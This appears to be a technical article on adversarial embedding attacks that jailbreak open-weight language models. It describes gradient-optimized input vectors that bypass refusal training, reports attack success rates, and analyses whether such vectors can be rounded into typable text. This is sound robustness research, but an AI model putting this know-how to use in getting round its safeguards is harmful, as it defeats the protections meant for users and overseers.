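# Whether Adversarial Embeddings Correspond to Any Real Text: The Geometry of Token Embedding Space

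## Tokens, embedding vectors and attacks that change them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes with vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers, so it first uses a lookup table to convert a prompt into vectors. The table holds one vector, called an embedding, for each unit of text, or token, and the model learns these vectors in training. Anyone with a copy of the model can skip the lookup and feed in other vectors. An adversarial embedding is a vector, or a short series of vectors, optimized to make the model do what its developers trained it not to do, usually answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

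Such vectors have worked very well against several open models. Their relevance to ordinary text is less clear, because a person typing into a chat window can only select entries from the table. It depends on where the optimized vectors lie relative to the table's entries, and on how the model responds to vectors in between.

### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

A program called a tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens, the text units that the model reads. A typical tokenizer would cut "Write a poem about rain." into six tokens: "Write", " a", " poem", " about", " rain" and the full stop, with each space attached to the word after it. It splits rare words into several tokens, so a finite list of tokens, called the model's vocabulary, can cover any text.

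Every token has an ID number that picks out one row of the embedding table, a matrix with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each coordinate of a vector. If the table has V rows and d columns, the poem prompt becomes a stack of six vectors with d numbers each.

These tables are large. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model of 2026, *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 248,320 and vectors of length 2,560, or about 636 million numbers. That vocabulary count includes reserved and padded IDs, so the number of tokens a user can produce by typing is slightly lower. The default settings for DeepSeek V4 in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config* are 129,280 tokens and a length of 4,096, or some 530 million numbers. Older vocabularies were smaller. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language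 Models* (2026) gives 201,088 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 and 32,000 for Llama 2, the 2023 family from Meta that much of the early attack research used. Within a family, the vocabulary hardly grows with model size. Meta's OPT has 50,272 tokens at both 125 million and 175 billion parameters.

The six vectors enter the first transformer layer together. For each position, the attention step computes a weighted average of transformed copies of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. A feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it started from, and the next layer repeats both steps with different weights. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, which yields a score z_k for each token k in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities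 by dividing exp(z_k) by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The software picks the next token from this distribution, appends it to the input and repeats the computation.

The first layer can apply the same arithmetic to any d numbers at each position, whether or not they form a row of the table. But ordinary training of a text-only model uses only rows of the table, so it shapes the model's behaviour on other vectors only indirectly.

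### Choosing tokens and moving vectors

A token attack can only use vectors from the embedding table. Suppose an attacker appends twenty tokens to a request and wants the combination that makes a compliant answer most probable. Llama 2's vocabulary allows 32,000 to the power of 20 combinations, or roughly 10 to the power of 90, which is finite but far too many to try. The attacker also can't move gradually towards a better token, because token numbers are labels rather than quantities, and token 501 is not slightly more of anything than token 500.

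The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG; Zou et al., 2023), uses the model's gradients. A gradient gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which some measure of error changes as that number rises. GCG uses these rates to guess which token swaps are promising, tests them on the model, keeps the best and repeats. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls this family of attacks brittle because each round has to convert a direction in continuous space back into discrete tokens.

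An embedding attack skips the conversion and applies gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to the input vectors. In training, gradient descent computes the slope of the error with respect to every weight and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input vectors this way instead.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, described a simple version of this for chat models. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, developed it into a full study. In simplified notation, each step of the attack computes a gradient g and then moves the optimized vectors v against its sign:

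$$g_t = \nabla_{v}\, \mathcal{L}\big(F(x \,\|\, v_t),\, y\big), \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}(g_t)$$

- $x$ is the stack of token embeddings for the request. These vectors stay exactly as the lookup delivered them.
- $v_t$ is the stack of optimized vectors after t steps. The experiments used 1, 5 or 20 of them.
- $\|$ joins the two stacks end to end, so that the optimized vectors follow the request.
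- $F$ is the model, with its weights frozen. It returns probabilities for the tokens of the answer.
- $y$ is the target, a short opening in which the model agrees to the request.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the target's tokens high probability.
- $\nabla_{v}$ takes the gradient of that loss with respect to the optimized vectors, and $g_t$ is the result.
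- $\operatorname{sign}$ replaces each slope by +1, −1 or 0 and discards its size.
- $\alpha$ is the step size, which was 0.001 throughout.

If a coordinate is 0.013 and its slope is positive, the next value is 0.012, however steep the slope is. All coordinates of all the optimized vectors change at once. The 2023 paper adds the perturbation to the prompt's own vectors instead of appending new ones. Its formula also has a plus sign before α, which must be a mistake, since a plus would raise the loss that the attack is meant to lower.

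In the 2024 experiments, the optimized vectors start as the embeddings of a string of exclamation marks, so a user could produce them by typing. After one step, almost every coordinate has shifted by 0.001, and very likely none of the vectors still equals a row of the embedding table.

### No limit on the change, and who can make it

Neither paper limits how far the attack can move the vectors, whereas most research on adversarial images requires the attacker to keep the altered image close to the original. Schwinn and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that they want to find the worst output the model can produce, and that their attacker has the model's weights on his own machine, so he doesn't need to hide the change or get past a text filter. The number of steps still limits the change, since 200 steps of 0.001 can shift a coordinate by at most 0.2. Whether that is a large shift depends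 on how far apart the token embeddings are.

Access is what separates the kinds of attacker. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) classes GCG and the embedding attack together as white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can see inside the model. That is right for building the attack, but it hides a difference in using it:

| Attacker | Needs, to build the attack | Needs, to use it |
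|---|---|---|
| Someone who finds wordings by trial and error | A text interface | A text interface |
| Token attack guided by gradients | The weights, or partial access to gradients | A text interface |
| Embedding attack | The weights | Control over the vectors that enter the model |

An attacker can send the tokens GCG finds as text to any chat service, and Zou and colleagues found that strings built on small open models also worked on large proprietary ones. Commercial services usually accept only natural language, so attackers can't send them optimized vectors. As Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2023, each model also has its own embedding space, so vectors fitted to one model cannot transfer directly to another.

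### How well the attack has worked

On the harmful requests that Zou and colleagues compiled, the 2023 version made Llama2-7b-chat produce the target opening every time, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes.

The 2024 paper tested four models on the same requests and counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases such as "Sorry". An individual attack fits its vectors to one request, while a universal attack fits a single set to all of them. The table gives the success rates for 20 optimized vectors, taken from the paper's results table, which differs slightly from its text.

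| Model | Individual, any checked step | Individual, first step that triggers the target | Universal, any checked step | Universal, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, chat) | 100% | 68.5% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| LlamaGuard (7B) | 100% | 95.8% | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 99.4% | 98.1% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 97.9% | 93.3% | 97.7% | 71.2% |

The "any checked step" columns are generous because the experimenters checked the output after every tenth of 200 steps and counted a request as broken if any of those outputs passed. Mistral's results are less informative than they seem because Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model without the refusal training that a chat model receives. The Llama 2 results are more informative. A single optimized vector broke 89.4% of requests at some checked step, and 53.8% at the first step that triggered the target.

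The paper quotes GCG's success rates as 56.0% on Llama 2 and 99.0% on Vicuna. The embedding attack's first-trigger results are the fairer comparison, and they show a modest lead over GCG on one model and none on the other. The embedding attack's main advantage was speed, since the paper estimates that an individual attack reached the target opening about four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks.

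The group also tested the method on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The model correctly answered 3.6% of a set of questions about the books, compared with 34.5% for the standard model. With a universal embedding attack, the share answered correctly at least once during the run rose to 30.9%. The attack optimized for an affirmative opening that did not contain the answer, so the information must have come from the weights and not from the optimized vectors.

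All of these are small models from 2023, and later work gives a less uniform picture. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested an embedding attack and eight attacks that retrain the weights on newer open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the embedding attack raised the models' harmfulness score only mildly compared with the retraining attacks. However, the comparison was uneven. Each retraining attack had 40 trial configurations per model, while the embedding attack had one because a single run took seven to eight times as much compute.

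*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence, suggests the opposite. Its experiments attacked the prompt's own vectors and ran for more steps. Without restrictions on the attacker, these attacks essentially always succeeded against every defence tested, even though the vectors kept almost the same length and direction. The defences could be usefully compared only when the attacker was restricted, for instance to changing 112 of the 3,584 coordinates in each of Gemma 2 9B's vectors. The two studies differ in models, attacked positions and length of run, so they do not flatly contradict each other, but neither supports applying the 2024 percentages to a current model.

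The scoring is another reason for caution. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging answers by their opening words gave GCG much higher success rates than having GPT-4o assess the whole answer. Keyword matching can err in the same way.

### Soft prompts

The operation is older than the attack and has a harmless use. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) adapted T5, a Google language model, to a task without changing its weights. They placed a few free vectors in front of the embedded input and adjusted those vectors by gradient descent until the model gave the right answers on labelled examples. They called these vectors a soft prompt, in contrast to a prompt made of words.

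In their notation, the text becomes a matrix of n token embeddings, the soft prompt is a second matrix of p vectors of the same length, and the model processes the two as one input. Schwinn and colleagues use the same procedure except for the target, the position of the free vectors and the exact optimizer, which is why the title of their 2024 paper includes "soft prompt". *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of parameter-efficient tuning methods, describes the method's appeal as turning a search over discrete prompts into a continuous optimization problem, and this advantage applies equally to an attacker.

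A five-vector soft prompt for the 11-billion-parameter T5 has only 20,480 adjustable numbers. With this model, prompt tuning with the default 100 vectors matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results.

Lester and colleagues also looked up the tokens nearest to their trained vectors. When they had started a vector from the name of an answer category, that name was typically still the nearest token after training. They could not otherwise interpret the prompts. Schwinn and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2023, writing that their attack yields "out-of-distribution embeddings that do not correspond to words".

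That sentence is almost certainly true if it means only that the vectors equal no row of the table. It leaves open whether some text has the same effect, or whether the vectors are so close to those of real tokens that the difference hardly matters. In the published version of the 2024 paper, Schwinn and colleagues also report that a model already compromised by an embedding attack can be used to create jailbreaks in natural language. This shows that an embedding attack can lead to harmful text prompts, but not that the optimized vectors themselves match any text. Whether these vectors correspond to anything a user could type depends on what "correspond" means.

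## What it means for an embedding to be realizable

Researchers who attack malware detectors faced this problem years before anyone attacked a chat model. A malware detector also computes with numbers, which are derived from the file it checks. An attacker can find numbers that fool the detector without knowing how to build a file that produces them, or whether such a file could exist.

### Attacks on files and attacks on features

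A detector for malicious PDF files uses a list of features, such as file size, how often a keyword occurs and whether the file contains a certain kind of object. The attacker needs a file that the detector labels harmless and that still runs the malicious code. It is much easier to change the numbers in the list until the detector labels them harmless, and only then try to make a file that matches them.

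In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, originally 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to search over feature lists. They pointed out that an attacker can't feasibly remove content from a PDF, and that adding content may change several features together. When features are discrete, the search passes through lists that no file has, and the attacker then has to find a feasible one nearby. They also worried that the search can end in a region with almost no training examples, where training has barely constrained the detector's output. The same worry applies to optimized embeddings.

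Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, called an attack realizable if it changes the file itself and keeps the malicious code working. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so a feature list that marks the object as present but lowers the file size may describe a file that no one can make. *CaFA* (2025), on attacks against database records, still uses the term, calling feature-space attacks often "unrealizable". *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) gives an example from network traffic, where the number of packets constrains the number of bytes, so an attack that changes the two independently may describe impossible traffic.

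The most careful treatment is by Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They call the set of real objects the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ and the set of feature vectors the feature space $\mathcal{X}$. A feature mapping $\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X}$ leads from one to the other. In most domains it is neither injective nor surjective, so several objects can share a vector, and some vectors belong to no object at all. Suppose an attacker starts from an object with features $x$ and finds a change $\delta^*$ that fools the classifier. He then has to look for a real object $z'$, and what he gets is

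$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

where $\eta$ collects the side effects of making the object valid. If he adds a function call to a program, for instance, he also has to add its parameters and imports. These extra features follow no gradient, so they may help the attack or spoil it.

Pierazzi and colleagues include text among their domains, with word embeddings as the feature space. For a language model, $\varphi$ is the tokenizer followed by the table lookup. Pierazzi and colleagues also require a realizable object to look plausible to a human and to survive preprocessing. These requirements make sense for an app that has to get past an analyst, but the present question doesn't need them, so here anything someone can type counts as text, even gibberish.

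### Four senses of "realizable"

A language model performs many layers of computation between looking up token embeddings and producing an output. An optimized vector could therefore match real text at the input, somewhere inside the model, or only in the output. The four senses of "realizable" below all concern optimized vectors that already make the model misbehave.

| Sense | Condition | What it guarantees |
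|---|---|---|
| Exactly realizable | Every optimized vector equals a row of the embedding table | The other three |
| Realizable by rounding | The attack still works when the nearest token embedding replaces each optimized vector | Behaviour |
| State-realizable | Some token sequence produces the same activation at a chosen layer and position | Behaviour, in a limited sense |
| Behaviour-realizable | Some token sequence, of whatever length, draws the same behaviour | None of the others |

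The guarantees in the last column are easy to check. If every vector is already a token embedding, rounding changes nothing, and the tokens themselves produce the state and the behaviour. If rounding to the nearest tokens preserves the effect, those tokens are a text that produces the behaviour, though the state will usually change a little because rounding moves the vectors. Conversely, a text that produces the same state may consist of tokens quite different from the nearest ones.

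Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, call the rounding step "unembedding". In slightly simplified notation, a vector $v$ goes to the token

$$\arg\min_{k} D(e_k, v)$$

where $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$ and $D$ is a distance, either the ordinary straight-line distance or one based on the angle between vectors. They propose three separate measures of what rounding does: how far the vectors move, how much the model's output scores change, and how much performance on the task changes. Only the last bears directly on whether an attack is realizable by rounding.

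State-realizability depends on the layer and positions at which states are compared. At the input, the state is the stack of embeddings, so a match at every position is an exact match. After the last layer, a match at the final position fixes the probabilities of the next token but not the rest of the answer, because later tokens also attend to earlier positions, where the text and the optimized vectors may have produced different activations. The guarantee in the table is therefore limited.

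Whether an embedding is behaviour-realizable depends on how narrowly one defines the behaviour. If "the same behaviour" means identical probabilities for every token of the answer, matching it is almost as strict a requirement as matching the state. If it means a useful answer to a request the model should refuse, many different texts could qualify. A very loose definition makes the question trivial, because an attacker could paste a forbidden answer into the prompt and ask the model to copy it. The interesting case is a text that gets the model to supply something the text does not contain.

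Some token sequences also can't be produced by tokenizing any text. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a paper on attacking search systems, found such sequences for common tokenizers, including that of BERT, an older Google language model. Suppose a vocabulary contains " poem" and the fragments " po" and "em". The list " po", "em" spells " poem", but a tokenizer given that string may always return the single token. Some rows of the embedding table also belong to control markers, which a tokenizer may treat as plain characters when a user types them. An exact match with the table is therefore slightly weaker evidence that an embedding is realizable than a prompt someone can enter.

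### A model with four tokens

A model small enough to check by hand shows how much the senses of "realizable" can differ. Its four tokens have the two-dimensional embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Its internal state is the sum of its input vectors. The model misbehaves when the product of the sum's two coordinates exceeds 0.05.

An attacker who may choose any vector tries (0.9, 0.1). The product is 0.09, so the attack works. The nearest token is (1, 0), about 0.14 away, which is very close given that neighbouring tokens are about 1.41 apart. But rounding the vector to (1, 0) gives a product of 0, which stops the misbehaviour. Moving the vector less than halfway to the token is already enough to stop it.

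No text can reproduce the state (0.9, 0.1) either. Every token has whole-number coordinates, so every sum of tokens does too, however long the prompt. But the two-token text (1, 0), (0, 1) adds up to (1, 1), whose coordinates have a product of 1, and the model misbehaves. An attacker who can only enter text can therefore cause the misbehavior through a state far from the optimized one.

Other inputs to the same model give other combinations:

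| Optimized input | Distance to nearest token | By rounding | State | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 | No | No | Yes |
| (2, 1) | 1.41 | No | Yes | Yes |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.9) | 0.14 and 0.10 | Yes | No | Yes |

The vector (2, 1) is ten times as far from its nearest token as (0.9, 0.1) is, yet the text (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) produces exactly the same state as (2, 1). The pair of vectors in the last row sums to (0.9, 1.0), which no text does, but the pair rounds to the text (1, 0), (0, 1), which triggers the misbehaviour.

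Every entry in the last column is "Yes" only because of the rule chosen for misbehaviour. Suppose the model instead misbehaves only when the product lies between 0.05 and 0.5. The vector (0.9, 0.1) still works, it is still 0.14 from a token, rounding still breaks it, and text still can't reach its state. But no text triggers the misbehaviour now, because the product of two whole numbers is a whole number. Changing the rule leaves distance, rounding and state the same but changes whether text can trigger the misbehaviour, which is all a defender cares about. The first three properties therefore don't logically determine whether such text exists. That also depends on how the model responds to the inputs that text can reach.

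### What the finiteness of the vocabulary proves

The simplest argument that adversarial embeddings match no text is that token embeddings take up no volume. A vocabulary of V tokens occupies V points in a d-dimensional space, so a vector drawn from any continuous distribution coincides with one of them with probability zero. The same is true if we include texts of every length, because there are only countably many of them, and a countable set of points also has no volume.

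An attacker optimizes the vectors rather than drawing them at random. In the 2024 attack by Schwinn and colleagues, each vector starts on a token and moves in steps of 0.001. It could return to that token if the upward and downward steps cancelled in every coordinate, or reach another if the two tokens' embeddings differed by a whole multiple of 0.001 in every coordinate. With thousands of coordinates, both outcomes are too unlikely to matter.

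The argument still holds even though computers can't store a continuum of values. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has 2 to the power of 65,536 possible bit patterns, a number with almost 20,000 digits, and a vocabulary uses only tens or hundreds of thousands of these patterns.

This argument proves little, because digital images are finite in number too. Each pixel in a standard image file takes one of 256 levels per colour, so an attack that treats pixel values as real numbers will almost surely produce an image that no such file can store. People still regard adversarial images as real, because rounding moves each value by at most half a level. Pierazzi and colleagues list the discretization of pixels as a constraint, but they treat images as a domain where an attacker can set any pixel freely. Finiteness matters only if the gaps between the available points are large compared with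 the changes an attack can tolerate.

A search can still take the gaps into account. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a film review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 words, each embedded in 128 coordinates. The gradient gave them a direction in which to push a word's vector, but "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite", so they replaced each word they changed with the dictionary word whose offset from the original best matched the signs of that direction. They changed the classifier's output on all 2,000 training reviews by replacing about 9 words in an average review of 71. In "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough. The classifier was small and had memorized those reviews, with 100% accuracy on them against 78% on new ones, so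 the success rate is weak evidence about modern models. Still, the text attack worked even though the finite-set argument held.

### The full argument, premise by premise

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) trained text classifiers on slightly perturbed word embeddings. Others had done the same with images to make models harder to fool. Miyato and his colleagues didn't intend their training as a defence, because "the perturbed embedding does not map to any word" and an adversary presumably can't reach the embedding layer. They used it to make classifiers more accurate, and the error on one set of film reviews fell from 7.39% to 5.91%.

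That was a modest statement about their own aims, and it doesn't imply that such training fails to protect against text attacks. Anyone who wants to dismiss embedding attacks as irrelevant to text needs a longer argument:

1. Optimized vectors lie far from the embeddings of real tokens.
2. The attack loses its effect when the nearest tokens replace the optimized vectors.
3. No text puts the model in the same internal state.
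4. No text draws the same behaviour from the model.
5. Therefore, embedding attacks are no guide to text attacks.

Even premise 4 can't support a conclusion this strong, because the two kinds of attack are connected by more than analogy. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on real objects exists only if an attack on the feature vectors exists. For a language model this is almost obvious, because the embeddings of a successful text are vectors that an embedding attack could have chosen. If no set of twenty vectors could break a model, then no set of twenty tokens in the same place could either. However, a failed embedding attack isn't enough to certify a model, because the search may have missed vectors that would have worked.

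Tong and colleagues tested the connection on PDF detectors. They retrained each detector on feature lists altered without regard to whether a real file could have them, then attacked it with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real files and checks that the malware still runs. For comparison, they also retrained the detectors on files EvadeML produced. The figures give the share of 100 malicious test files on which the attack failed.

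| Detector | Before retraining | Retrained on altered features | Retrained on altered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (uses file structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost (uses file structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R (uses file content) | 2% | 100% | 96% |

Training on attacks that might not be realizable helped every time, but whether it helped enough depended on the features. The detectors trained on EvadeML's files were also fragile against other attacks on real files. The ones trained on altered features stayed robust once Tong and colleagues barred the training attack from changing features that the malware needs to work. PDF detectors are very different from language models, but these results are evidence against the idea that an unrealizable attack carries no information. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) takes a similar view for language models. It calls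 embedding attacks impractical in the real world but considers them as a way to predict real-world robustness with little compute.

It is more defensible to conclude that a successful embedding attack doesn't prove that a text attack exists. This follows from the definitions, without any of the four premises. If someone established premise 4 for a given behaviour, text attackers could not obtain that behaviour, and a defender could reasonably stop worrying about text attacks aimed at it. The other three premises can at most make premise 4 more plausible, as the four-token model shows.

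The evidence for those three is uneven. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue for a version of premise 3 that concerns vectors added inside the model, and leave open whether some text comes close to the same state. They sometimes write as if the result also covered behaviour, though they report prompts that get past a model's refusals through quite different states. On rounding, *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that moving to the nearest token often changes the embedding more than the attack can tolerate. Patel and colleagues likewise say that soft prompts lose all their benefit when rounded. They suggest this is partly because token embeddings are sparse, which probably leaves any soft prompt far from the nearest one.

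That suggestion is premise 1, and it isn't obviously true of attacks, because the successful vectors in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* changed little in length and direction. The two results may not conflict, since Patel and colleagues refer to the distance to the nearest token, while *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* compares the vectors with their starting point. We can't say whether premise 1 holds until we choose a unit for "far".

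## Measuring the distance: norm, cosine and nearest neighbour

Embeddings have no natural unit, so a distance can be interpreted only by comparing it with other distances in the same embedding table. Training could produce a table whose entries have magnitudes around 0.02 or around 1. If each vector has thousands of coordinates, a distance of 1.5 would be large in the first table and tiny in the second.

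Researchers mostly use three measures. For an optimized vector $v$ and the embedding $e_k$ of token $k$, both with $d$ coordinates, they are

$$\|v\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} v_i^2}, \qquad \cos(v, e_k) = \frac{v \cdot e_k}{\|v\|\,\|e_k\|}, \qquad \delta(v) = \min_k \|v - e_k\|$$

The norm $\|v\|$ is the length of the vector. It involves no token, so it can only show whether $v$ is unusually long or short beside the rows of the table. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. The nearest-neighbour distance $\delta$ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the closest token. It mixes length and direction:

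$$\|v - e_k\|^2 = \|v\|^2 + \|e_k\|^2 - 2\,\|v\|\,\|e_k\|\cos(v, e_k)$$

A large distance can mean that $v$ is too long, that it points elsewhere, or both.

### What a longer vector changes in the model

Many transformers normalize the input to each block, that is, to each attention or feed-forward step. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square, $\mathrm{RMS}(x) = \|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$. As *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) points out, multiplying a vector by a constant multiplies its root mean square by the same constant, so the two cancel. Let $N$ be the normalization, $A$ the output of the first attention step at this position, and $c$ any positive number:

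$$N(cv) = g \odot \frac{cv}{c\,\mathrm{RMS}(v)} = N(v)$$

$$cv + A(N(cv)) = cv + A(N(v)) = c\left(v + \tfrac{1}{c}A(N(v))\right)$$

The first line shows that the attention step receives the same input whatever the vector's length. The second line gives the state after the model adds the step's output to the vector. The next normalization removes the factor $c$ in front of the bracket, but not the $1/c$ inside it. If an attacker doubles the length of a vector, the first attention step therefore computes the same output, but that output is half as large relative to the vector it is added to.

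Length therefore matters, though less directly than Euclidean distance suggests. If a vector points the same way as a token embedding but is ten times as long, the distance between them is nine times the embedding's length, yet the first attention step treats them alike.

The cancellation is slightly inexact in practice, because implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. It also fails in models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to the token embedding before the first normalization. The older method in *Layer Normalization* (2016) is also unaffected by rescaling, and because it first subtracts the average of the coordinates, it is unaffected by adding the same number to every coordinate. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that layer-normalized vectors always lie on an ellipsoid. The same holds for RMSNorm, since the division gives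 every vector length $\sqrt{d}$ and the gains then stretch that sphere. Normalization therefore puts an attacker's vector on the same surface as the normalized token embeddings, however far out it started.

This doesn't make cosine the right measure, because the gains stretch some coordinates more than others, which makes the angle between two rows of the table different from the angle between the normalized inputs. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that in some regularized linear models the cosines between learned embeddings are not unique, and that in others they depend on the kind of regularization. Their proofs don't cover language models, but they expect similar hidden effects in deep networks.

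### When the measures pick different tokens

Suppose token A has the embedding (2, 0), token B has (0, 1), and an attack produces the vector (0.6, 0).

| Token | Cosine with (0.6, 0) | Distance from (0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 1 | 1.40 |
| B = (0, 1) | 0 | 1.17 |

Token A is nearest to the vector by cosine similarity because the two point in exactly the same direction. Token B lies at a right angle to the vector but is nearest by Euclidean distance, only because it is shorter than A.

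Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, analysed this effect while building a language model that generates text by gradually removing noise from embeddings. They shrink the embedding of a token $i$ towards zero without changing its direction, and calculate when a shorter token $j$ becomes the nearer one. With $n_i$ and $n_j$ for the two norms and $a_{ij}$ for the cosine between the tokens, it happens once the remaining fraction of $e_i$ falls below

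$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{n_i^2 - n_j^2}{2n_i\,(n_i - n_j a_{ij})}$$

For A and B this gives 3/8, so B becomes the nearer token once the vector is shorter than (0.75, 0). Jia and his colleagues call the effect spurious and rank tokens by cosine instead. That makes sense for their purpose, because the shrinking is a by-product of adding noise. For an attack the choice is less clear, because the length of a vector affects the later layers. It is probably worth trying both measures when rounding an optimized vector to a token.

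### The scale of one embedding table

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* reports that the entries in the embedding table of R1-Llama 8B, a reasoning model built on Llama, have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Each embedding vector has 4,096 coordinates, and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. The figures that follow are calculated from these numbers, assuming that the entries average zero and that all embedding vectors have about the same length.

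A typical token embedding has a squared norm of 4,096 × 0.02² ≈ 1.64, so its norm is about 1.28. Two such embeddings at a right angle are √2 × 1.28 ≈ 1.81 apart.

The standard deviation of 0.02 is calculated over the whole table, so it doesn't determine how the vectors are arranged. If every token shared a component that made up half of its squared length, the entries could have the same standard deviation while typical tokens lay only 1.28 apart. The 1.81 is the distance between a typical pair, so token spacing, the distance from a token to its closest neighbour, must be smaller.

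The scale still helps to interpret the step size in the attack by Schwinn and colleagues. A step of 0.001 in each of 4,096 coordinates moves the vector by 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064, or 5% of a token's length. Taking 200 such steps in the same direction would move it 12.8, ten times a token's length, while changing the signs at random from step to step would move it about 0.9. The attacked models have different scales, so these numbers only give the order of magnitude, but they show that a limit of 0.2 per coordinate hardly restricts the attack.

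### What random directions would give

A cosine of 0.07 with the nearest token looks like no relation. To tell whether it is unusually low, we need to know the cosine between a vector unrelated to the vocabulary and its nearest token.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) works out the distribution of angles between vectors whose directions are uniformly random. As the number of dimensions $d$ grows, almost all of the angles approach 90 degrees, with a typical deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ radians. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64 of a radian, or 0.9 degrees, so a random vector typically has a cosine of about ±0.016 with any given token. *ABID* (2020), a paper on estimating the dimension of data, notes that the same distribution applies to any rotation-invariant cloud of points, such as a spherical Gaussian, so the vectors don't need equal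 lengths.

The best match in a vocabulary is better than a typical one. Jia and colleagues calculate that the largest of 130,067 independent standard normal numbers is about 4.44 on average, and the value for 128,256 is almost the same. Dividing by 64 gives a cosine of about 0.07. On these assumptions, the best-aligned token in the vocabulary is 86 degrees away from a random vector. If the vector is as long as a token embedding, the distance between them is about 1.75, less than 4% shorter than the distance to a token at a right angle.

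A token can be the nearest to a vector by cosine and still be almost orthogonal to it. Jia and colleagues added random noise to token embeddings and measured how much it took for another token to become nearest. Their formula predicts that this happens for half of the tokens when the noise is 14.4 times as long as the embedding, and on real embeddings they measured 14.2. At that point the cosine with the original token has fallen to about 0.07, roughly equal to the best chance match among the other tokens. Lester and colleagues found that a soft prompt vector typically kept its starting word as its nearest token, but this is only weak evidence that the vector stayed close to that word. Optimization doesn't move vectors at random, but a vector could move a long way before another token became nearest.

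Random directions are a poor model of the table itself, however. In eight pretrained models, Jia and colleagues found that over 94% of token pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. A table of 128,256 tokens has 8.2 billion pairs, and if their directions were random in 4,096 dimensions, only about one pair would fall outside that range. If even 1% of real pairs did, that would be 82 million. Most real tokens are nearly at right angles to each other, but a token can have neighbours far closer than chance would give it. The token spacing of a real table therefore has to be measured rather than calculated from its dimensions.

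### Comparing with token spacing

Patel and colleagues measure how far soft prompts lie from text by averaging the squared distance to the nearest token, and treat a smaller value as better. That compares the distance with zero, which only vectors identical to a token embedding reach. Dividing by the token spacing $s$ makes the number easier to interpret:

$$s = \operatorname*{median}_k \; \min_{j \neq k} \|e_j - e_k\|, \qquad \rho(v) = \frac{\delta(v)}{s}$$

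Near $\rho = 1$, the vector is about as far from the closest token as tokens usually are from each other. If a table like the one above had a measured spacing of 1.28, a random vector with the same norm as a token embedding would have $\rho \approx 1.4$. An attack whose vectors also had $\rho \approx 1.4$ would then be no closer to the vocabulary than random vectors are.

If token $k$ is a distance $s_k$ from its closest neighbour and $v$ is less than $s_k/2$ from $k$, then $k$ must be the nearest token to $v$. By the triangle inequality, every other token is more than $s_k/2$ from $v$. Spacing varies between tokens, so this check needs $s_k$ rather than the median spacing.

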